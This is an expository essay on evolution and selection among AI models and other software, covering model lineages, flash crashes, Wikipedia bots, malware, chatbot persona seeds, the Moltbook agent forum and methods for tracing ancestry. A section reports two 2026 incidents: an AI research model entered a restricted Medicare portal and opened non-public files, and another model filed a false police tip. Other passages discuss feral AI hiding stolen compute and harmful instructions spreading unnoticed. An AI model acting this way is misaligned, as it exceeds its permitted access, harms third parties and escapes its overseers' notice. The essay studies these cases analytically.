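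Even the first kind of evidence could reflect correlated traits, because developers who choose permissive licences may also make better models. To rule this out, a developer could publish many similar models, randomly assign them short or long cards, and count each one's descendants. Researchers would also need repeated snapshots of the site, since one snapshot doesn't show what a card contained when someone decided to build on the model.

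Repository metadata doesn't show whether a model itself has changed. A developer can replace a model's licence without changing its weights, or fine-tune it to give dangerous advice without changing its tags. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared behaviour directly by giving the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families. The answers clustered by family, so related models resemble each other in behaviour as well as metadata. The families also grew more alike over time, which could mean that developers borrow from one another, train on similar data or pursue the same goals.

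### Linux and a bacterium

Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds released in 1991, has a much longer public record. Israeli and Feitelson studied 810 versions of its kernel, the central part of the system, from a period of 14 years, an average of one version every six days. The kernel grew from 10,000 lines of code in the first version to more than 12 million by 2010. Growth of about 3 percent a month would produce that increase, so someone who installed every version would rarely have seen a dramatic change.

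Yan and colleagues compared the kernel with the bacterium *E. coli* in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010). They mapped which of the kernel's functions (pieces of code that each do one task) call which others. For the bacterium, they mapped which genes switch other genes on or off.

The control networks of the Linux kernel and *E. coli* are both hierarchies, but they have different shapes. *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) reports that more than 80 percent of the kernel's 12,391 functions control others, compared with less than 5 percent of the bacterium's genes. Linux programmers save time by having many functions call the same few general-purpose ones. As a result, four out of five Linux modules overlap with others, compared with only 5 percent of those in *E. coli*.

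The most connected functions in Linux changed quickly, even though they are reused so widely that a mistake in one can break many things at once. In the bacterium, random mutation and selection leave the most connected genes little freedom to change. Each new use of a shared function in Linux can expose a problem, and programmers can fix it and test the parts that depend on the function before they release the new version.

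Rapid change in heavily used parts may therefore be a sign of design, but comparing one operating system with one bacterium can't establish a general rule. The contrast may also depend on scale. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* examined whole software packages instead of functions, and found a highly modular network, much more like those of genes.

When programmers repair a shared function in the Linux kernel, every part of the kernel that calls the function uses the repaired version. A fine-tuned AI model, however, has its own copy of its parent's weights, so a flaw can remain in thousands of existing descendants after the original developer has fixed it in the parent.

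### How model families grow and disappear

New abilities often enter the public record through a few founder models. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the Hugging Face family trees to study vision-language models, which process images as well as text. These models were rare in the main open families until late 2024, then became much more common.

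Very few vision-language models came from fine-tuning a text model. Text models had 22,928 fine-tuned children, and only 50 of these were vision-language models. Fine-tuned children of vision-language models usually kept the ability to handle images (1,005 of 1,526). About 60 percent of vision-language models had no recorded parent.

Cebrian concludes that the ability to process images spread from rare founders. The most common parent model accounts for 28 percent of the recorded fine-tuning links between vision-language models. But many of these models contain an existing text model, so some apparent founders probably have unrecorded parents. Engineers also have to add the parts that process images, so the ability's first appearance in a family is better evidence of design than of selection.

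The number of models fine-tuned from a given model is the closest measure of its fitness in these records. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) fitted curves to this number over time. The same kind of curve fitted downloads less well, so a model's popularity and its reproduction can change differently over time.

Leading model families can lose their position within a few years. According to Longpre and colleagues, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI made up 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. By then, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 percent of downloads of models less than a year old.

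Models also seem to go out of use faster than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. The peak came about four years after release for models from 2019, and a year and a half after release for models from 2023. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23 percent shorter for each later year of release.

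Part of this shortening may come from the data ending in 2025, because a model released in 2023 could not have shown a peak after four years. Trišović left out models that were still gaining users and got similar results with different minimum ages, but neither step can detect a late revival. If the shortening is real, it matters for the speed of evolution, because faster replacement means shorter generations.

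"Disappearance" can mean several things. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) lists 53 model families and counts 29 as discontinued because they had no new release from 2024 onwards. People may still use those models every day. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describe some communities that persist and others that move from one model to another. When a community moves on, a model can lose the people who maintain it while its file stays online.

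### What the repositories leave out

Public repositories don't include the models that companies keep private, or the many private copies of public models that firms fine-tune for their own use. If selection were strongest inside companies, the family trees of public models could look stable while most of the change happened elsewhere.

Some ancestry is also missing from the records of public models. Hugging Face records a parent only if someone declares it. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, which Unceta and colleagues count as inheritance, without mentioning the source. Other researchers try to infer parentage from the models themselves, as in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026).

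Deletion biases the record further. Three repositories in the sample for *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) became inaccessible during the study, perhaps because their owners deleted or renamed them. Longpre and colleagues could count past downloads only for models that were still public when they collected the data. If developers uploaded 1,000 models of each of two types, then deleted 100 of the first and 600 of the second, a later snapshot would contain 900 and 400. Someone who saw only that snapshot might conclude that developers had always preferred the first type.

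Companies can also shut down their closed models, and then nobody outside the company can run them again. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 7,067 scientific papers that used at least one closed model that has since been shut down. They made up 34 percent of the papers that used closed models from major providers.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and run it for a million customers, while an automated test can download another model every day and do nothing with it. Longpre and colleagues found that such automated downloads inflated the counts for older models, so for many of their results they counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. This limit also excludes later downloads by people who actually use the models.

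Linux has better data than AI models on what people install. Pang and Maslov (2013) examined which software packages were installed on more than two million Linux computers. An equivalent survey of AI models would have to record which models, including private ones, each computer runs and how often.

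## Observations of bots, trading programs, malware and AI agents in use

Repositories record which programs people copy, but not what those programs do when they run. Evidence of how programs behave comes from stock markets, websites and company logs, where researchers can often see behaviour in detail but can rarely tell which program descends from which.

### Price jumps too fast for people to stop

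In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched millisecond records of US stock prices for jumps too fast for any human trader to follow. They counted a jump when a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 15 a day according to Laly (2019) in *HFTs and Flash Events*. A revised version of the 2012 paper appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

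Most of the jumps were far shorter than the limit. Jumps lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting between 900 and 1,000. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The sizes of jumps lasting more than one second followed a power law, the same statistical pattern as slower price movements. When the researchers included shorter jumps, the pattern broke down, and for crashes this began at about 650 milliseconds. They concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer time scales, but machines alone set them on shorter ones.

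Johnson and colleagues attribute the jumps to crowding. In their model, each agent looks back at the last few price movements and follows a strategy for responding to them. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they look back at only a few movements, which leaves few strategies to choose from. If 1,000 agents look back three movements, the model has 16 strategies, and more than 60 agents share each one on average. If they look back ten movements, there are 2,048 strategies, more than two for every agent. By the model's formulas, prices swing at least six times as much in the crowded case, because large groups of agents buy or sell at the same moment. Johnson calls such a group a "cyber mob" in a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013).

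The study doesn't show evolution, though the word "ecology" suggests it. Prices don't show which program made a trade, let alone which older program that program came from. In the model, each agent keeps the same few strategies and uses whichever has done best lately, which is learning, not selection among agents. The study illustrates two price jumps that lasted 25 milliseconds, far too short a time for a firm to replace a program.

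Selection could still act between jumps. If firms drop programs that lose money and copy those that make it, the surviving programs might become more alike, which would worsen crowding. Testing this would require the firms' records, but firms keep their trading algorithms secret.

### Were machines the cause?

Later studies cast doubt on the explanation. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined large US companies during 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the price by at least 0.5 percent in about 60 percent of the jumps, and by more than the 0.8 percent threshold in more than 40 percent of them.

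A single large order can make a price jump when few people are offering to trade near the current price. Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at 100 dollars and the next offer is at 101. An order for 600 shares buys all 500 and then another 100 at 101, which raises the price by 1 percent. The exchange may record this as many separate trades because it matches the order with one seller after another. A person can place such an order, so these jumps don't require programs to react to one another. But programs can place large orders too, and Braun and colleagues had data only to the nearest second, so their result doesn't show who caused the jumps.

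*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended the work to 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with much more precise timestamps. By 2019, algorithms handled 92 percent of US stock volume. The counts do not show the steady rise in jumps that we would expect if machine trading were the main cause.

| Period | Companies | Jumps | Jumps per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
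| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |

The first period includes a financial crisis, which raised its total. The last period includes 28 January 2021, when a rush to buy certain stocks produced 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines. Without that day, the 2021 rate is 9.7. The samples also contain different companies, so we can't tell from the table whether machines made jumps more common.

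Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before a jump, a sign that offers had become scarce. They think brief shortages of offers explain many of the jumps, whoever is trading. That would also explain why Johnson and colleagues found the most jumps in the shares of banks, which were at the centre of the crisis.

Knowing who made each trade might not be enough to find the cause of a price swing. The US Treasury had such data for a sudden swing in government bond prices in October 2014, but its report found no single clear cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can deduce the behaviour of a system of people and machines from the people or the machines alone.

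### Ten years of Wikipedia bots undoing each other's work

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that fix links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive editing. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016, published in *PLoS ONE* in 2017) counted how often these bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010.

On English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over ten years, while the average person undid other people's edits three times. But bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits undo someone else's work. People typically responded to one another after two minutes, a day or a year, while bots typically responded after about a month. Some pairs of bots went on undoing each other's work for years. Spread evenly over the ten years, 105 reversals would be less than one a month,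 and an editor who watched a single article would probably see none of them.

Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions, whose naming rules differed slightly. They blamed a lack of coordination between the bots' owners. They expected that the conflict had already ended, because Wikipedia began keeping these links in a central database, Wikidata, in 2013.

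Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that most of these reversals were not conflicts. Their clearest example is Addbot. In 20 days of March 2013, it removed 146,614 links that other bots had added to English Wikipedia. By the earlier paper's method, this would be the largest bot fight on record. But Wikidata had made the links redundant, Addbot's operator had described the job in advance, and Wikipedia's committee for approving bots had agreed to it.

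To see how typical this was, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 cases of one bot undoing another's edit in seven languages, up to the end of 2016. Half of the reversals in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit. In 93.2 percent of cases on English Wikipedia, the other bot did not respond on that page. They then read edit histories and discussions, talked to people involved, and sorted the cases by the reasons in the bots' edit summaries. They concluded that the great majority were routine maintenance.

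The delay alone is weak evidence that the bots are not in conflict, because a bot that works through the encyclopedia once a month would be slow to respond even in a real conflict. The unanswered reversals are more persuasive, since a conflict needs both bots to reverse each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues had reported that bots often reverse each other in turn, but both findings can be true because the studies counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair page by page. If bot A undoes bot B's work on five pages and B undoes A's on five others, the reversals look mutual across the pair, even though no single page has reversals in both directions.

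Neither study traced how bots' code was copied or changed, so neither is about evolution, but their disagreement matters for anyone who looks for evolution in activity logs. Reversals between bots in English Wikipedia articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. Much of the rise was a planned clean-up, but the evidence for that was in written discussions, so someone with only the counts might conclude that a behaviour had spread and then died out.

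### Forty years of malware

Viruses and worms have spread between computers since the 1980s, longer than any other self-spreading software outside the laboratory. Boudry sees the limited damage they have done as a reassuring precedent for feral AI. He describes them as constantly mutating, although he and Friederich had earlier classed most viruses as non-mutating. The two descriptions are consistent if most of the change comes from malware writers or from disguises they built into the software.

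| Source of change | What later copies inherit | Could it continue without an author? |
|---|---|---|
| An author releases a new version | Whatever the author changed | No |
| A program automatically alters its appearance as it spreads | The same abilities in a different disguise | Yes, but no new abilities accumulate |
| Copying produces new abilities that later copies keep and build on | The new abilities | Yes, with no obvious limit |

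Selection can act on all three, because the versions that antivirus software misses survive and authors borrow from malware that has worked before. Only the last row describes open-ended evolution of the kind seen in Tierra, and there is no well-known case of malware evolving this way in the wild. Malware usually copies itself exactly, and random changes to machine code tend to break it, so selection has little working variation to act on.

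The malware record therefore shows that self-copying, billions of possible hosts and constant pressure from defenders are not enough to produce runaway evolution. It is much weaker evidence about programs that can rewrite themselves competently. Language models can rewrite prompts without breaking them, so AI agents may not face the shortage of useful variation that holds back malware.

A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that a feral AI would have to steal a great deal of computing power, which would be hard to hide. Most malware was small enough to avoid this problem. The objection is strong for a system that has to train or run a large model on stolen machines, but weaker for an agent whose prompt and notes fit in a small file and whose model runs on a company's servers. The company could, however, cut that agent off.

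Forty years is also a short record for ruling out a rare event. If runaway evolution had a constant 7 percent chance of starting each year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record also contains only malware that somebody found. It could lack a strain that had become very good at hiding, though one that spread widely enough to cause serious damage would be hard to overlook.

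### Chatbot personas that users pass on

Text can spread too, when readers choose to copy it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes personas, or characters played by chatbots, that seemed to spread this way. Lopez read hundreds of accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened", posted long manifestos it had written, and then shared material meant to bring out similar personas for other people. Lopez calls these personas Spiral Personas because so many wrote about spirals.

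The material came in two main forms. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in a new conversation. "Spores" are fuller descriptions of a particular persona, which let a user restore it later, sometimes on another company's model. Both can carry inherited traits, as a system prompt does. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half the attempts produced a persona of the expected kind. This is the essay's best evidence of heredity, but Lopez doesn't report how often the same model produced such personas without a seed.

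Users certainly copied seeds, since some published them and others reported starting with them. The seeds also varied. But Lopez didn't count the copies of each seed, so nobody can tell from the essay whether some spread more because of their content. Some users deliberately wrote and tested seeds to make them work better, so even a steady improvement could have resulted from design.

Many of the similar personas may also have had no common ancestor. Lopez thinks the main themes usually arose independently. One reason for this view is that users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights on other people's pages. Copies of one model will often respond alike, and even a rare response will occur many times among many users. If each of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users in Lopez's estimate had one conversation a day, and one in 10,000 of those turned to spirals, there would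 be 19,000 new cases a day without anyone copying anything.

The timing also points to changes in the underlying model. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. The main suspected cause is a 27 March update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most widely used model. The phenomenon subsided noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. A change in how one model behaved would explain both the increase and the decline without any selection among seeds. Text that spreads by copying could also fit this timing, since it can seem to take off suddenly and would decline if it depended on a model that disappeared.

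In the comments, one reader rejected the comparison with parasites. The reader argued that if people believe a chatbot is conscious and in distress, posting its messages is misguided charity, and calling it infection is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Another replied that a message can spread whether or not it is true. Lopez answered that something can be a parasite even if its host means well, and that an infected ant might also be happy to spread its fungus.

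Selection depends on whether some messages lead people to make more copies than others do, regardless of who is right about the word. The first reader was right that explaining such a difference requires knowing why people share the messages. Researchers could write seeds that differ only in whether they claim to be conscious, assign them at random to willing participants, and count how many people pass each one on. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the parasite view would predict. One possible prediction is that personas that harm users so badly that the users stop posting should leave fewer copies than milder ones.

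### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number at over two million. If agents reuse what they read in one another's posts, a phrase or instruction could spread through the site without a person choosing to pass it on.

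Something like this seemed to happen immediately. *Let There Be Claws* mentions "viral templates" such as Crustafarianism, a mock religion about memory and identity. But it analyzes the network of who commented on whose posts, and it warns that public posts can't show how much people had prompted their agents to write. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states more confidently that no humans take part. This seems too confident, given that a security report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026) is titled *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*.

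*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites earlier work which found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day, but that they mostly broadcast and replied to each other much less than people do on Reddit. A separate study of 44,000 posts classed 27 percent as harmful, with higher rates in discussions of governance. A message could therefore reach many agents quickly, but these findings do not show that agents copied harmful messages more than harmless ones.

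*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) addresses copying more directly by looking for signs of templated imitation in the text. Its results suggest that the agents either produced a thin imitation of human conversation or behaved socially in ways quite unlike people. Two posts with the same template can still have separate origins, because many agents may run on the same few models, all of which learned from human forums.

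Researchers could establish a neutral baseline by running the same models with the same instructions but hiding other agents' posts from them. Any similarity between the resulting posts would come from the models, and only similarity above that level on the real site would suggest copying. They could then date each version of a template and count its later copies. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a public archive of the site that could supply the posts, though not the private instructions that owners gave their agents.

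### How long unwanted actions went unnoticed

Two incidents disclosed in 2026 give a rough idea of how long it can take people to find out what an AI agent has done. In each, one company's model did something unwanted. Neither is a case of evolution, as nothing suggests that a changed copy inherited the behaviour or spread because of it.

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 September, the company informed the government agency that runs the site, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, but Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model opened non-public files.

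The 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice to the government include two delays. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing old activity after another incident. The company therefore took about eight weeks to discover the breach and nearly four more to tell the government. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared early findings sooner.

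The other incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form there to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News (2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

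Delays this long would matter if a population of agents were changing at the same time. Suppose the insurance firm replaced its agents daily, and 1 percent of them carried a harmful instruction that gave them a 5 percent advantage. After about 58 days, the time OpenAI took to notice its breach, 15 percent of the agents would carry the instruction. After 84 days, 38 percent would.

Two incidents can't establish a typical delay, and both were eventually found by a company. A gradual shift could take longer to find than either. An investigator can recognise the particular log entry that a break-in or a false tip leaves, but a harmful instruction spreading through a population may appear only in entries that each look normal.

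## Methods for reconstructing hidden ancestry and detecting selection

To tell whether a harmful instruction is spreading by selection, an investigator needs to know which agents descend from which. The simplest method, direct tracking, records the parent of every copy when the copy is made. At twenty new agents a month, the insurance firm would need only 240 entries a year.

Recording ancestry is much harder in larger populations. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson (2024) report in *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* that common evolution simulations produce about 200 million copies a day. A program can save memory by deleting the entries of lineages that have died out. But when a population is spread over many machines, they have to exchange messages to determine which lineages are extinct, and this takes time and network capacity.

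Lost messages are a more serious problem. Suppose a server in Dublin copies an agent to a server in Singapore, the message recording the copy goes missing, and 10,000 agents later descend from that copy. Even if every later entry is correct, nobody can tell how those 10,000 agents are related to the rest.

### Tags that every copy inherits

Hereditary stratigraphy avoids a central record by storing evidence of ancestry in the copies themselves. It works as follows:

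1. Each new program inherits its parent's series of random tags, in order.
2. It adds one new random tag of its own.
3. The tags have no effect on what the program does, so they don't affect its chances of being copied.
4. To compare two programs, a researcher reads both series from the oldest tag onwards and looks for the first mismatch. The two lineages must have split by that generation.

Here are two short series of one-bit tags:

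| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tags first differ in generation 5, so A and B had different ancestors in that generation. Their last common ancestor lived in generation 4 or earlier. The matches in generations 6 and 8 are coincidences.

The match in generation 4 could be a coincidence too. Two independent one-bit tags match half the time. Eight-bit tags have 256 possible values, so two independent ones match one time in 256. False matches make programs look more closely related than they are. If programs keep every tag, the estimated split is on average one generation too late with one-bit tags and 0.004 generations too late with eight-bit tags. Moreno and colleagues point out that researchers can calculate this bias and subtract it.

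To build a whole family tree, a computer groups the series by their shared beginnings, as a dictionary groups words by their first letters. The tree branches wherever the series diverge.

### Which tags to discard

After a million generations, a full series of one-bit tags would take 125 kilobytes in every program. Some of the largest simulations run on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip with more than 800,000 small processors, each with 48 kilobytes of memory in total. The programs therefore keep a fixed number of tags and overwrite the rest.

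Discarding tags makes the dates less precise. If two programs have kept only their tags from generations 100 and 200, and the tags match at 100 but not at 200, the last common ancestor could have lived in any generation from 100 to 199.

Programs can keep evenly spaced tags or keep more of the recent ones. Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, give the precision of each method for 256 one-bit tags. After a billion generations, it works out roughly as follows:

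| When the lineages split | Uncertainty with evenly spaced tags | Uncertainty with mostly recent tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generations ago | 10 million generations | 130 generations |
| 900 million generations ago | 10 million generations | 117 million generations |

Researchers compared keeping mostly recent tags with keeping evenly spaced ones by simulating populations for 100,000 generations and checking the reconstructed trees against complete records. They repeated each test 20 times. Keeping mostly recent tags usually worked best, especially under strong selection, where evenly spaced tags missed nearly all the recent branching. Evenly spaced tags sometimes did better when drift was the only force. For users who don't know what to expect, the guide recommends giving half the space to each method.

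Tag size involves a similar choice, since 256 bits can hold 256 one-bit tags or 32 eight-bit tags. The eight-bit tags produced almost no false relationships but left more branching points unresolved. Overall, the one-bit tags gave more accurate trees.

### Accuracy and scale

In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of a reconstructed tree by taking three programs at a time and checking whether the tree correctly showed which two were most closely related.

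| One-bit tags per program | Groups of three that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37 percent |
| 16 | 19 percent |
| 32 | 10 percent |
| 64 | 2 percent |

These figures come from 20 small simulations, each with 100 programs evolving for 500 generations without selection. The same paper reports two much larger reconstructions, each with a billion programs sampled from a simulation on the Cerebras chip. The largest trees from the previous method had only 10,000 programs. The simulations made 954 trillion copies, and recording them directly at 16 bytes per copy would take about 15 million gigabytes. Each reconstruction took less than three hours. The error rate of the billion-program trees is unknown because there was no complete record to check them against.

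The method also copes well with lost data, because a missing sample removes only one tip of the tree, while a missing entry in a direct record can disconnect a whole branch. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of 226 million programs over 5 million generations, from which the researchers kept about one program in a million. A hardware fault then began to corrupt data copied from one strip of the chip, damaging 0.03 percent of the samples. The researchers could exclude the bad samples and kept using the chip for two more months.

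Prompts and model files in ordinary use don't carry such tags. The insurance firm could add a series of tags to each prompt, but the model would read them and might behave differently as a result. A model that rewrites prompts might also change or drop the tags. Keeping them in a separate file would work only as long as people copied both files. Merged models are also a problem because the standard method assumes one parent, though researchers have begun to extend it to several.

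Tags also show only how programs are related, not what their ancestors did. The 2024 guide recommends saving occasional "fossils", complete copies of programs from earlier generations. For the insurance firm, these would be the prompts of agents it has shut down.

### Inferring the ancestry of untagged models

For a model without tags, researchers can look for traces of its parent in its weights and behaviour. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (January 2026) tests whether one particular model is a fine-tuned descendant of another. The method starts by building a third model from the two:

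third model's weights = parent's starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

The starting weights are the parent's weights before its own training. The subtraction isolates what fine-tuning changed, so the third model should represent what the child lost or altered. If the child comes from this parent, the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost should add up to the parent's knowledge.

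To check this, the researchers asked all three language models the same 300 questions, collected five answers to each, and converted the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs of models whose ancestry was known, then combined the lists from the child and the third model. The final score measured how closely the result matched the parent's list.

In one family of image classifiers, parent-child pairs typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparent-grandchild pairs 0.54 to 0.57, and unrelated pairs no more than 0.2. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore separated related models from unrelated ones, and a cut-off of 0.7 identified parent-child pairs.

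The error rates for language models were also low:

| Model family | True descendants found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97 percent | 2 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| Four other families | 98 to 99 percent | 1 to 3 percent |

These results come from about a hundred language models. They are good enough for checking one suspicious model, but not for searching a whole repository. If a developer checked a million models, of which 1,000 descended from its own, a search that found 98 percent of the descendants and wrongly matched 2 percent of the other models would return 980 true descendants and about 20,000 false ones.

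### How ancestry can become untraceable

Each further round of fine-tuning lowers the score. In tests with image classifiers, distant descendants still scored higher than unrelated models, but the gap narrowed. The evidence for language models is more limited because the researchers lacked suitable grandparent pairs and used siblings instead.

Distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's outputs, is harder to detect because the new model doesn't inherit any weights. The researchers distilled an image classifier into a smaller one of a different design. They then trained a third model, with the original design, to imitate the smaller one, and compared its weights with the original's. The comparison revealed the ancestry in 76 percent of cases when the smaller model was 65 percent accurate, but in only 36 percent when it was 49 percent accurate. The original classifier was 90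 percent accurate, so hiding the ancestry this way meant losing much of its accuracy.

Removing half of a language model's weights made its ancestry harder to detect but badly damaged the model. An easier way to obscure ancestry is to fine-tune the model on an unrelated model's answers to the questions used in the ancestry test. An examiner can counter this by using new questions.

Merging may also make the method fail. The formula assumes that the difference between parent and child comes from fine-tuning, but in a merged model it includes whatever came from the other parents too. Some of the models tested were merged, but the researchers didn't report a separate error rate for them, so it is unknown how much merging affects the method's accuracy.

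The method also requires the weights of both models and the parent's starting weights. Those starting weights weren't available for Meta's Llama 3.1, so the researchers could test descent only from models that others had fine-tuned from it. An outsider can't use the method to check whether a company's private model descends from a public one unless the company or a court provides access. The method doesn't work for prompts, which have no weights.

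### What the shape of a tree reveals

A family tree can offer evidence of selection even if nobody knows which trait was favoured. In a population of 1,000 that changes only by drift, everyone's last common ancestor lived about 2,000 generations ago on average. But if a variant with a 10 percent advantage takes over, it does so in about 145 generations. Nearly everyone then descends from its first carrier, so most of the tree's branching happened within that period.

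Moreno and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. Drift preserved old branches, while repeated takeovers by favoured variants left most of the branching in the recent past. The sudden loss of tracer labels in the experiments with random bytes was a related sign.

However, a shallow tree doesn't prove selection, because drift alone can produce one. With the uneven copying considered earlier, where the variance in offspring number is ten, drift puts the last common ancestor about 200 generations ago. That would be hard to tell from the 145 generations of a takeover driven by selection.

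A deep tree doesn't rule out selection either. When the population was divided into separate islands or niches, old branches survived even though selection continued within each group. AI companies that rarely copy from one another could have the same effect. Singhvi and colleagues also note that populations kept deeper trees when mutations could only be harmful. Selection removed bad variants in those populations, but no variant took over.

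### Comparing close relatives

A stronger test compares relatives that differ in one trait. Suppose the insurance firm's records contain 20 cases in which one copy of a prompt gained the warning about rising prices and another copy of the same prompt didn't. If the copy with the warning left more descendants in 16 of the 20 cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the warning gave no real advantage and there were no ties, the copy with it would leave more descendants in 16 or more cases about 0.6 percent of the time.

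This comparison also helps detect biased rewriting. If the model that edits the prompts tends to add the warning, the warning will keep appearing on separate branches of the tree, but copies with it won't leave more descendants than copies without it. The comparison can still mislead if the edits that added the warning usually changed something else too.

A neutral baseline can reveal an unexpected bias. Moreno and colleagues expected lineages in their simulation to wander randomly across the chip, but many moved steadily from the bottom to the top. This happened because the system that moved programs between processors slightly favoured that direction, not because the programs had evolved to travel upwards. The researchers corrected the bias.

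Repeated runs are good at ruling out drift. If a trait is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that it rises in all of ten runs is 1 in 1,024. But biased rewriting pushes a trait in the same direction in every run, so repetition can't distinguish it from selection. Telling them apart requires a neutral population like the one in the market study by Pilgrim and colleagues.

### What is missing for AI in use

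Nobody can run the AI market of 2026 ten times. Different companies and countries use many of the same models and copy one another's ideas, so they don't provide independent repetitions. If the same trait becomes more common at ten companies, it could have spread from one of them or come from a model they all use.

A single firm could create a neutral baseline. The insurance firm could set aside twenty agents, choose at random which of them to close and copy, and keep their prompts separate from the rest. The firm would lose some sales, and drift would be strong with only twenty agents. No one could do the same for a public ecosystem, because nobody controls the copying there.

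Ancestry trees are easier to obtain, but only for some kinds of AI. Public repositories record many parents, and lineage attestation can check some of the missing ones. For private models and informally shared prompts, there is usually no record of ancestry and no way to reconstruct it. Even with a good tree, detecting a small selective advantage would require the large samples or long waits calculated earlier.

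### An assessment of evolvability

Since most of this evidence is lost unless somebody saves it, Rana and Singh want developers to assess whether a system could evolve before they release it. The question they want assessors to ask is whether the system can "become a lineage". The insurance firm would give mixed answers on their five properties:

| Property | What to look for | The insurance firm |
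|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The system can start new instances by itself | No, the manager starts every agent |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or added weights persist | Yes, in the prompts |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification | Yes, someone edits each copied prompt |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, user attention, sales or evasion affect what survives | Yes, monthly earnings |
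| Access | Browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's own systems | Depends on what the agents may use |

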